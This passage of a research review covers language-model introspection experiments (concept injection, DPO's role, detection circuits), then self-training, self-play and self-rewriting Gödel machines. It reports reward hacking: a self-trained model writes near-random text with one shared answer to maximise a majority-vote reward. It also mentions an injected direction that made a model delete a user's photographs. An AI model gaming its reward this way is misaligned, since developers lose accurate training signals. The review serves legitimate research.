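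Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had shown a Llama model short first-person statements, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Each statement had one of two labels, based on a score computed from the model's own activations. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new statements, apparently by monitoring the activations that produced them. But Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict some of these labels at least as well from the raw input vectors, before any layer of the network had processed them. When they used labels unrelated to the statements' meaning, the model was little more accurate than always guessing the most common label. In a similar test, Gemma-3-27B had to predict whether stored knowledge or contradictory text had more influence inside it. Its accuracy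 on one set of labels was 48 per cent, while a classifier that saw only two names from the prompt reached 57 per cent.

Concept injection avoids this particular problem. The prompt is the same whether or not there is an injection, so it contains no clue.

### Failed replications and flattened probabilities

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no success in reproducing Lindsey's result on that open model by his strict standard, at any injection strength or layer tried. Lederman and Mahowald had found detection in the same model. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the strict standard requires a model to both detect the injection and name the concept correctly, in the right order. A model that detects an anomaly without identifying its content will usually fail.

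The same post discusses "causal bypassing", a worry raised by Morris and Plunkett in 2025. A drug might give people a fever and, through a separate effect on the brain, make them say that they have one. Their reports would be accurate, but the fever would have played no part in causing them. An injection could work the same way. Morris and Plunkett still identified concept injection as the existing test that best rules this out.

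*Introspection or entropy?* proposes a specific route by which an injection could bypass the state. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. A disturbance that makes the network less certain of everything raises its entropy, and this alone can create apparent detections. Suppose a model normally answers the question about injected thoughts with "no" at 99 per cent and "yes" at 1 per cent. The log odds against "yes" are ln 99, or about 4.6. If an injection shrinks them to a quarter of that, the probability of "yes" becomes

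$$\frac{1}{1+e^{4.6/4}} \approx 0.24$$

The model would then report a detection on about a quarter of the trials without having detected anything. The same disturbance should also produce false answers to factual questions, which can be tested by checking whether "yes" becomes more likely there too. *Introspection or entropy?* concludes that current open models fail both the internality and the metacognitive criteria, and that their reports correlate with their states but are not introspective.

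The evidence on this point conflicts. Lindsey found no rise in positive answers to unrelated questions, and Lederman and Mahowald found that injections substantially lowered the probability of "yes" relative to "no" on such questions, the opposite of what flattening would do. Flattening therefore can't fully explain the results on Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B. It could still explain results on other models and part of Qwen's strange confidence that it has hands.

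### A signal that models do not report

Many apparent failures of introspection may be failures to report what the model detected. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which almost always denied that anything had happened when questioned. They then used a logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last one. They found clear signs of detection partway through the network, but these signs grew weaker in the final layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in their larger models. On trials where a model denied any injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often between 10 and 1,000 times higher than on control trials.

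Kulveit and colleagues then gave the Qwen model accurate information about how introspection in language models might work. Its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. This is evidence against the view that such reports are just a habit of agreeing, because a general readiness to say yes should have raised both rates a lot.

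The information may have made the model more willing to report a small signal it already had, rather than better at detecting injections. The rise in detection from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent is about 5.4 in log odds. If the prompt had added 5.4 on every trial, and false positives ended up at 0.6 per cent, they would have started at about 0.003 per cent, too rare to show up in most experiments. Under this simple assumption, the prompt changed the threshold for reporting an injection but not the gap in log odds between trials with and without one. That agrees with the team's description of the ability as latent. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, the team's own summary, notes that even under a plain prompt an injection shifts the model very slightly towards "yes".

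The same experiment also tested whether the model could tell which concept had been injected. The team used nine concepts and measured how much information the model's answers carried about the injected one. If the nine were equally common, perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The answers carried 0.61 bits without the added information in the prompt and 1.05 bits with it, roughly equivalent to narrowing nine candidates down to six and to four. The team concludes that this rules out a generic response to noise. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept raises that concept's probability anyway, and that the experiment doesn't clearly separate this effect from recognition. The objection seems right about the 0.61 bits, but the rise is harder to explain this way, because the injections were the same and only the prompt had changed.

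### The evidence after a year

Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of these results for the research organisation Eleos AI in *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December. He also reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the evidence other explanations could account for. One complication he studied is that models often deny having mental states because of how they identify themselves as AIs. A model may therefore say "no" for reasons unrelated to what it can detect, which makes even failures hard to interpret. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that such complications can explain much of what looks like metacognitive access and generally undermine the case for it.

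His conclusion depends on an assumption he states openly, that we should not presume current training is likely to produce introspection. Someone who thought it likely would read the same mixture of weak signals and odd biases as the early form of a real ability. But the assumption seems fair for language models, since next-token prediction on human text does little to train a network to report its own states.

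The most promising candidates remain the large proprietary models, which outsiders can't test in this way. Shiller argues that researchers with special access now have to show that their models are different, because other factors can account for similar behaviour in open models. The Claude models in Lindsey's study all predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so his figure of 20 per cent is a poor guide to newer systems. An obvious next step is for Anthropic to run the gaslight condition and the questions about hands and other models on its current Claude models.

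### What should count as introspection

Experiments can't settle all of the disagreement, because researchers use "introspection" to mean different things. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a lightweight definition on which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. They argue that even this definition excludes a model's description of how it wrote a piece of creative text, which looks introspective.

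*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* uses a stricter definition, under which a system introspects if it gets information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Whether detecting an injected concept meets this definition depends on who the third party is. Someone who sees only the prompt can't tell an injection trial from a control trial, so a model that detects one injection in five has an advantage over them. An engineer who can read the activations could probably build a detector that needs little computation and is right far more often than the model. Lederman and Mahowald, who also helped write that paper, treat Lindsey's result as a demonstration of privileged access.

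Singh and colleagues think privileged access is still not enough for introspection. Every computation in a network uses its activations, including non-introspective ones such as classifying a film review as positive. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of the activations passes a threshold. The rule would detect strong injections reliably, and the altered state would cause its reports, but it would not represent its state *as* a state. High accuracy alone would not show that a language model differs from this rule. Researchers would need evidence of a monitoring mechanism that is separable from the process it monitors.

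Singh and colleagues direct this at theories on which introspection is a kind of inner sense or a thought about a thought. Other philosophers think that people know their own minds mostly by inference, using much the same methods they apply to other people, and a language model could meet that standard more easily. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* takes an even stricter view, on which introspection in the standard cases means deliberately attending to a conscious experience. On that view, even an accurate representation of one's own states might not qualify if it is unconscious, and no injection experiment could settle the matter.

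Humans don't clearly pass the stricter tests either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance to their own results, in which a model correctly detects that something is unusual but makes up an account of what it is.

Their question about a different model is the most direct test so far of whether a language model represents a state as its *own*. At many layers, Qwen did not distinguish an injection into itself from one into another system, but at the best layers it did, at least statistically.

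## Which stage of training produces the detection of internal states

Some finished models can detect a concept injected into them, even though ordinary training includes no such injections and no training score depends on noticing one. Researchers can trace this ability by testing copies of the same model saved at different stages of training. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, using Lindsey's test on open models.

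The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injected thought on 42.3 per cent of control trials and on about 40 per cent of trials with an injection, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. The finished version detected 38 per cent of injections and made no false claims. Subtracting the rate of false detections from the rate of true ones gives a score of zero to a model that always says yes, always says no or answers at random.

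OLMo-3.1-32B is more informative because its developers published a checkpoint after each stage. Its base model made many false claims. After supervised fine-tuning it scored −11.5 points, meaning it claimed injections more often when there were none than when there was one. The marking may be partly responsible, because strong injections can garble replies and the judge counted garbled replies as "no". After the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), false claims fell to about zero and the score rose to +9.8.

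### What DPO rewards

DPO is a form of preference training. Each example has a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*. The loss compares the model being trained, π_θ, with a frozen copy of the model it started as, π_ref:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

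The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model has to move from its starting point to reduce the loss. Before training, both fractions are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the rejected one, the bracket rises to 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. The model can also lower the loss just by making the rejected answer less likely. Fine-tuning on good answers, by contrast, gives it no examples of what to avoid.

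To find out which part of DPO matters, Macar and colleagues trained OLMo in several ways on the same 5,000 preference pairs. They started from the fine-tuned checkpoint in all but one case, where they started from the base model.

| Training | True minus false detections (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
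| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone | −13.5 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | −15.6 |
| DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 |

The detection of internal states comes from training on the contrast between a better and a worse answer, and the training has to favor the better one. The failed fine-tuning runs also included the preferred answers, so exposure to good text isn't enough.

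The subject of the answers matters much less. When the researchers left out any one domain, such as mathematics, code or safety, the score stayed between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on a single domain gave scores from +3.8, for safety, to +14.9, for multilingual data. One would expect the safety data to produce the highest score if models learned to detect injections from examples of how an AI should talk about itself.

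The effects are still small. Even after standard DPO, the model both detected and correctly named a concept on only 7 per cent of injected trials. Applying DPO to the Gemma base model gave a best score of +4.6, far below the +38.2 of Google's finished version. Google's full training recipe evidently includes something that this experiment didn't reproduce.

### How the circuit works

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the finished Gemma model by injecting concepts at layer 37 of 62. They used transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate part of a layer and break its computation into features. Each feature responds to some pattern, often one a person can recognise.

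Soon after the injection, mostly around layer 38, a very large number of features become more active as the injection gets stronger. The researchers call these "evidence carriers". Each responds mainly to disturbances in one direction. For example, injecting "granite" activates a feature for geological terms. Some more general carriers respond to interjections and informal transitions in text.

From layer 45 onwards, "gate" features push the answer towards "no". They are most active when there has been no injection, and the evidence carriers suppress them. In simplified form, the push from a gate is

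$$g=\max\left(0,\; b-\sum_i w_i e_i\right)$$

where *b* is the default push towards "no", *e_i* is the activity of carrier *i* and *w_i* is how strongly that carrier suppresses the gate. If the default push is 10 and an injection activates 40 carriers that each subtract 0.2, the push falls to 2 and the model can answer "yes". No single carrier is essential, and very different injections can have the same effect.

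The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. Resetting the top gates to their values from a run without an injection cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into clean ones made the model claim a detection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. Removing the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "yes" had no meaningful effect, so the model seems to report an injection mainly because its default "no" response is suppressed.

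A simpler explanation, that some concepts happen to point in a direction that means "yes", does not account for all the detections. To test it, the team injected the difference between two detectable concepts, and then the same difference reversed. A single direction could trigger a detection in at most one of the two cases, but 23.3 per cent of the pairs produced a detection in both.

The main gate shows this pattern clearly in the finished model and only weakly in the base model, which suggests that post-training built much of it. Macar and colleagues say they did not identify how.

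### Mechanistic studies from autumn 2026

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a similar separation of functions, found without transcoders. Zou, Sun and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions, or nowhere, and asked fully trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to name the position or answer "none". A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether a model reported any position. One or two heads in a later layer, depending on the model, affected which position it reported.

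Zou and colleagues then gave the middle-layer heads their outputs from an injection at one position and the later heads their outputs from an injection at another. The models named the later heads' position about 38 to 40 per cent of the time and the middle-layer heads' position at most 5 per cent. When the middle-layer heads had their normal outputs, the models mostly answered "none", even if the later heads supplied a location. In Gemma3-27B, by contrast, Macar and colleagues found no attention head that was critical by itself. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. To name a position, a model has to carry information between positions, which is what attention heads do. Zou and colleagues also did not study the parts of the network that process information within a position.

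Researchers have also studied when a model becomes able to report what it has learned. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) extended Plunkett's earlier experiment on hidden preferences to Qwen3-32B, training it only on product choices made for 100 fictional characters. After 1,000 steps, the preferences revealed by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but only 0.25 with the weights the model gave when asked to describe its preferences. By 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

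Between those two points, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this information had to appear early enough for existing mechanisms to put it into words. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences accurately. When they restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. The preferences belong to characters the model plays, so these are not quite reports about the model itself. Still, training on a task led to accurate reports that the training never rewarded.

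Models don't always report an internal state, even when it affects their behaviour. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, took a direction that other researchers had linked to pain and injected it into three open models. Just before a model answered, a probe could distinguish the direction from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B named the pain in none of 2,880 trials, although the same direction made it much more likely to delete a user's photographs. Ferrara also tested Qwen models with an adapter that removes the trained habit of denying feelings, and they still didn't report the pain.

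These studies agree that a network can contain information about its own state without reporting it, and that whether the information reaches the answer depends on a separate mechanism. They disagree about where the mechanism is. The three studies just described tested only post-trained models, so they can't show which stage of training created that mechanism.

### Teaching a model to report injections

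If a network already has information about its internal states, a little training in reporting it should greatly improve detection. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, added at one layer, on examples from 400 concepts. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points without causing any false claims. Such a small change must mostly have helped the network use what it already computed.

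Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of injections of concepts it hadn't trained on, up from 7.9 per cent before fine-tuning, and named 71.2 per cent correctly. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore teach detection if the examples are about injections. The fine-tuning that failed in the OLMo experiment used ordinary answers.

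The trained detectors recognised vectors made by other methods only when those vectors pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors. The training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 82.8 to 13 per cent, and raised the share of harmful requests the Qwen model complied with from 1 to 23 per cent. Detecting an injection didn't help the models resist it. In a test with factual questions, injections aimed at a wrong answer succeeded more often after the training than before.

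Such training can even use the pretraining objective. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) inject a concept into one of ten numbered sentences and train a small model with next-token loss to predict that sentence's number. The loss rewards self-monitoring here because the correct token depends on what happened inside the network.

### New sensitivity or a reliable "no"

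The OLMo result may mean that a general objective, aimed at helpful answers about code and translation, produced a modest form of introspection. Alternatively, the base model may already have been sensitive to disturbances, and DPO may only have taught it to say "no" unless something was clearly wrong.

Two studies show that the sensitivity exists much earlier. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B and asked which it was. The base model, without any post-training, was right 89.6 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 11.1 per cent. After only 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, about 0.15 per cent of the total, a probe could already find the altered sentence with 98.3 per cent accuracy while the model itself was still guessing. A probe did better than chance even on a network with random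 weights. A disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, so reporting its location needn't involve any general ability to inspect oneself. (The base model's accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent when the injection was at layer 6 instead of layer 0.)

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, disturbed activations without using concepts, either by setting some to zero at random or by adding random noise. The base version of OLMo-3.1-32B could tell which of two sentences they had disturbed. This ability appeared late in pretraining, well after the model could answer simple questions about the sentences. But when shown one sentence and asked whether there had been a disturbance, the model answered at chance.

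After supervised fine-tuning, the model said "yes" more often as the disturbance grew. DPO then made "yes" less common at every strength, and reduced it even more for questions with no correct answer, such as whether an unseen coin had landed on heads. It did not reduce "yes" answers to questions whose answer was plainly yes. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that DPO raised the model's threshold for saying "yes" without making it less sensitive. Their conclusion is close to the default-denial interpretation, except that the denial applies to uncertain questions generally, not just those about the model's own state.

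A higher threshold can't fully explain the results with injected concepts. The Gemma base model answered "yes" about equally often with and without an injection. If those answers came from an internal signal crossing a threshold, the signal must have been about the same in both cases, so a higher threshold would have lowered both rates together and couldn't have produced 38 per cent with an injection and zero without. Later training must also have connected the disturbance to the answer. In the noise experiments that connection appeared after supervised fine-tuning, whereas Macar and colleagues saw it only after DPO. The experiments differ in several ways, including the kind of disturbance and whether the model chose between two options or wrote a free reply, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

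Once the connection exists, many apparent changes in introspection may be changes in the threshold for reporting a detection. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse harmful requests, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false claims rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. If the signal is normally distributed across trials, the later figures put injected and control trials about 1.8 standard deviations apart. With the same separation, a threshold strict enough to limit detection to 10.8 per cent would produce false claims in about 0.1 per cent of control trials, which could easily be measured as zero. On this assumption, refusal training had raised the threshold for reporting an injection but had not weakened the ability to detect one.

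The connection may also not be specific to self-monitoring. In experiments by Kulveit and colleagues, injections hardly affected answers to easy factual questions. But on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections raised the probability of a false "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. This pattern is consistent with injections weakening a general tendency to answer "no" when uncertain.

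Most likely, pretraining and the network's design make the model sensitive to its internal states, and post-training teaches it to use that sensitivity in its answers and to say "no" reliably when there is no disturbance. This weakens the missing-step objection only slightly. Developers did not aim any of these stages at self-monitoring, but noticing an artificial disturbance is far simpler than understanding one's own reasoning well enough to improve it.

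A better test would measure sensitivity separately from the threshold. Researchers could run the base, fine-tuned and DPO checkpoints on the same injected and control trials and record the odds of "yes" on each. They could compare every injected trial with every control trial and calculate how often the injected one has higher odds, with 50 per cent meaning no sensitivity. If DPO only teaches denial, this figure should stay the same while the average odds fall. If DPO creates the ability, the figure should rise from near 50 per cent.

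Researchers could also fine-tune the earlier checkpoint to answer "no" using only trials without injections, and then inject a concept. If the model stops answering "no" when the concept is injected, learning to say "no" was enough to produce detection. If it still answers "no", DPO must have taught it something more.

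## Systems that train on their own output

Noticing an injected concept is of little practical use to a model, but judging its own answers can be very useful. A model that trains on its own filtered answers can do the filtering itself, so nobody has to supply the correct answers. In each round, the model scores several of its answers to each problem, and developers fine-tune it on the high-scoring ones.

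### How a model can learn from its own answers

The obvious objection is that no new information enters this loop. Processing data can't add information that the data didn't already contain, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. And as shown earlier, plain next-token training on a model's own samples doesn't change its weights on average.

Scoring breaks that balance. If every answer *y* has a fixed score *w(y)* that decides how much it counts in training, the expected change is proportional to

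$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[w(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\right]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y w(y)\,p_\theta(y)$$

The sum on the right is the model's average score, so training pushes that score up. If all answers score the same, the change is zero again. The loop can therefore help only if the model's scores contain information missing from its usual answers.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that models can often judge answers better than they produce them, because checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it. Training a model on the answers it rates highest concentrates its probability on them, which the paper calls sharpening. The simplest rating is the probability the model gives to a whole answer. Suppose a model starts with method A 60 per cent of the time and then spreads its probability evenly over ten endings,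 giving each complete answer a probability of 6 per cent. It starts with method B the other 40 per cent of the time and nearly always finishes the same way, giving that answer a probability of 36 per cent. A model that picks the most likely word at each step will start with A and miss the answer it rates highest overall. Drawing many answers and comparing their ratings would find that answer, and training on the highest-rated answers lets the model produce it at the first attempt.

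The team tried this with Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model. They drew 50 answers to each problem, kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, and fine-tuned the model on the answers they kept. Accuracy rose by 19 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems but by only 2 per cent on school arithmetic, compared with the original model's word-by-word choices. These figures somewhat overstate the typical gain, because the team chose promising combinations of model and task and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

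Sharpening also has a limit that Huang and colleagues call coverage. A model can't select an answer it never draws, and in the worst case the number of samples needed grows in proportion to one over that answer's original probability. An answer with a probability of 1 in 20 takes about 20 draws to find, and one with a probability of 1 in a million takes about a million. (Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can do better, but the proof needs extra assumptions about the model.)

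### The generation-verification gap

How much a model can gain from one round depends on how much better its answers are after it has filtered them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define this difference as the generation-verification gap:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

*J(f)* is the average quality of model *f*'s answers, and the first term is their average quality after a judge *g* has scored and filtered them. In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model.

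If a model has a 40 per cent chance of answering each problem correctly and draws eight independent answers, at least one is right with probability 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98 per cent. A perfect judge choosing among them could therefore raise accuracy from 40 to 98 per cent. A judge that does no better than chance would leave accuracy at 40 per cent with the same eight answers, so the gain depends on how well the judge recognises correct ones.

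Most real judges are somewhere in between. If 40 per cent of the answers are right to begin with, and a judge accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, then 0.32/(0.32 + 0.18), or 64 per cent, of the accepted answers are right. If training reproduced the accepted answers exactly and the judge stayed equally good, a second round would raise this to 83 per cent and a third to 93. But the judge has already accepted the wrong answers that survive the first round, and it will probably accept them again.

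Song and colleagues observed this kind of saturation. On school mathematics problems, the gap shrank to nearly zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast for models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. The models' answers also became less diverse. A single answer was more likely to be right than before, but a large batch was less likely to contain any right answer, perhaps because the models had rejected rare correct ones.

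Some tasks had no gap to begin with. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen2 model was right 41 per cent of the time, and filtering its own answers improved this by less than one percentage point. A model that never learned who won a match can't recognise the right answer either. On four-by-four sudoku, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from about 9 to 26 per cent, but smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing. The smallest models often couldn't improve at mathematics either. Self-training therefore depends on the model having learned to judge answers in earlier training.

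### Learning to add longer numbers

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) reports taking a transformer from 10-digit to 100-digit addition by training it on its own solutions. In the most detailed addition experiment, the model had only 14 million weights and began with two million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written backwards so that the units came first. It then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits, and the researchers trained it on those answers without filtering out wrong ones. They repeated this with 18 digits and so on, and the model became nearly perfect at sums of up to 100 digits.

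The method works because a model that has learned 16-digit addition can usually do 17-digit addition too. This was less reliable when numbers were written in the normal order, and training that started from 10 digits collapsed within ten rounds. The model's most common mistake was leaving out digits, so the researchers discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98 per cent for sums of up to 70 digits.

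For multiplication, the team trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On problems with five digits by six, the models were right 31 per cent of the time on average, but the answers that passed this filter were right 93 per cent of the time. Agreement is good evidence here because models with different random starting points tend to make different mistakes. Without a filter, errors in one round produced more errors in the next, which the team calls an error avalanche.

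Sharpening doesn't fully explain this result. The original model would almost never have produced a correct 100-digit sum, however many times it tried. The rule it had learned determines the answer to every longer sum, but finding those answers still takes computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) formalizes this idea with a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. By this measure, computation can create information, even though the data-processing inequality, which ignores limits on computing power, rules this out.

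As training went on, the model could also handle larger jumps in length, a small case of one improvement making the next easier. When Lee and colleagues used larger jumps in multiplication, the model needed 19 rounds instead of 41 to get from five-digit to ten-digit numbers. But they decided when to increase the difficulty, based on accuracy on test problems with known answers. Few tasks have a measure of difficulty as clear as the number of digits.

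### When models agree on wrong answers

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each problem and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. At first this worked about as well as reinforcement learning with the true answers. But on a set of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

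The reward jumped at the same moment, because the model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. All 32 answers then agreed, and the objective gives the highest possible reward for full agreement, whether or not the answers are correct.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to a problem towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, training reinforces the right one. But if one wrong answer comes up 45 per cent of the time, training drives the probability of the right answer towards 0.

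This makes it surprising that majority voting works at all on hard problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain that training adds up the changes from hundreds of problems and applies them to the same weights, so a problem's own label accounts for less than 1 per cent of the effect on how the model answers that problem. In the first training batch for a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, the vote was wrong on 76 of the problems they analysed, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of those 76.

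What matters more than the number of errors is whether they push in the same direction. If each label has an independent chance ε of being wrong, the expected update is

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{true}}$$

where *G*_true is the update from correct labels. With 30 per cent of labels wrong, the update is 40 per cent as large but points the same way. When the researchers instead chose the same number of errors by a common rule, marking long correct answers as wrong and short incorrect ones as right, the direction was lost. Giving the same final answer to every problem is about as common a rule as there could be, which would explain why the collapse is so complete once it starts. Even before any collapse, true answers had an advantage, and the model trained on them finished ahead.

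Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse by using only the easiest third of the problems, taking all the votes from the original model, or stopping early. But votes from the original model never improve, and stopping at the right time requires some problems with known answers. In a later study, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting failed under prolonged training in every model except one specialised in mathematics, and even that model collapsed when the reward was its own confidence. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that all such methods eventually collapse whatever their settings, and concludes that they exploit existing knowledge rather than create new abilities. Salvaggio's comparison with a howling loudspeaker fits these loops.

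### Problems that the model sets itself

A model can also generate its own problems. The strongest recent example comes from Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, who used Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a mathematical proof. They started with 3,323 problems and three copies of a 7-billion-weight prover. For each problem that the first copy (the Solver) hadn't yet proved, the second (the Conjecturer) wrote an easier related one. The third (the Guide) scored how relevant and clear the new problem was. The Conjecturer's reward was

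$$R=(1-s)\times R_{\text{guide}}$$

where *s* is the fraction of the Solver's attempts that succeeded. A problem solved once in eight attempts therefore earned 7/8 of the Guide's score. Problems that were impossible or too easy earned nothing.

After 6.3 million attempted proofs, the system had solved more of the 3,323 problems than a 671-billion-weight version of the prover did with four attempts at each. This comparison favours the smaller self-play system, which had well over a thousand attempts at each problem and trained on its successes. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative. The self-play system solved nearly 10 per cent of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved.

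Without the Guide, the Conjecturer learned to write long, convoluted statements, more than 80 per cent of which joined several claims with "or". The Solver could prove many of them but learned little from doing so. The Guide raised the estimated long-run solve rate from 65.5 to 67.1 per cent, a gain not much larger than the uncertainty in such estimates. The researchers also had to inspect the problems repeatedly and rewrite the Guide's instructions.

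In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed human data from the training itself. They started with two untrained networks, one that wrote short computer programs and another that learned to predict the programs' output with ordinary next-token loss. They rewarded programs that pushed the second network further in the direction it had already been learning, because rewarding programs for being hard to predict would have favoured random noise. The second network's predictions of text, images, speech and music improved steadily with more computing power, although it had never trained on any of them. Training on programs drawn at random from the same programming language helped much less.

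The networks had fewer than 25 million weights, and the team used some natural data to choose the training settings. Still, the result shows that self-generated data can teach general patterns, such as copying and recursion, without the facts about a particular world that a model normally learns alongside them. Those facts have to come from outside.

Such a curriculum can keep growing only if training is accurate enough. *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (2026) builds on a mathematical model by Chen and Li, in which problems form a network and neighbouring problems are about equally hard. The number of solved problems grows exponentially if the training error is below Φ²/2, where Φ measures how easily a random walk gets from one part of the network to the rest. If Φ is 0.2, the limit is 2 per cent. The limit is higher if the system keeps track of which problem each new one came from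 and avoids going straight back to it.

### How much an outside check helps

With a proof checker, the model's own judgement no longer limits its training. A wrong proof earns no reward, however confident the model is. But coverage still matters, because the checker can only reward proofs the model finds. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, eight attempts will produce a proof less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Easier problems can serve as steps towards harder ones, but checking proofs doesn't show which ones are worth proving. Even with every proof checked, Bailey and colleagues estimate that their system would level off after solving about two thirds of the problems.

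An outside check also catches only the errors it tests for. Lee and colleagues trained models to find paths through mazes and compared two partial checks. Checking that every move was legal helped much more than checking that the path ended in the right place. Software tests have the same weakness, since a program can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody included. This matters for agents that edit their own code, because they often rely on such tests to decide which changes to keep.

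For essays or advice, there may be no reliable check. *SCOPE* (2026) extends self-play to such tasks by letting a model's task-setter and judge read documents that its solver has to find for itself. In creative writing, it beat training on human-selected data by up to 7.4 points. The documents add outside information, but a model still judges the writing, so errors in its judgments can become part of what it learns.

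These results weaken the claim that a model can never get beyond the examples people give it. They are weaker evidence that a system can direct its own improvement, because people still chose the theorems, the lengths of the sums and the rules for rewarding new problems.

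## Systems that rewrite their own code

When a model trains on its own answers, its weights change but the training procedure, which people wrote, does not. A program that can edit its own code could change that procedure too. Schmidhuber (2003) gave the first rigorous design for such a program in *Gödel Machines* and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs running side by side. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and may do so quite badly. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever the programmer knows about the environment, and the cost of every computation. The axioms also define the machine's utility, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

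$$u=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here *r(τ)* is the reward at time *τ*, *t* is the present and *T* is the end of the machine's life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code})$$

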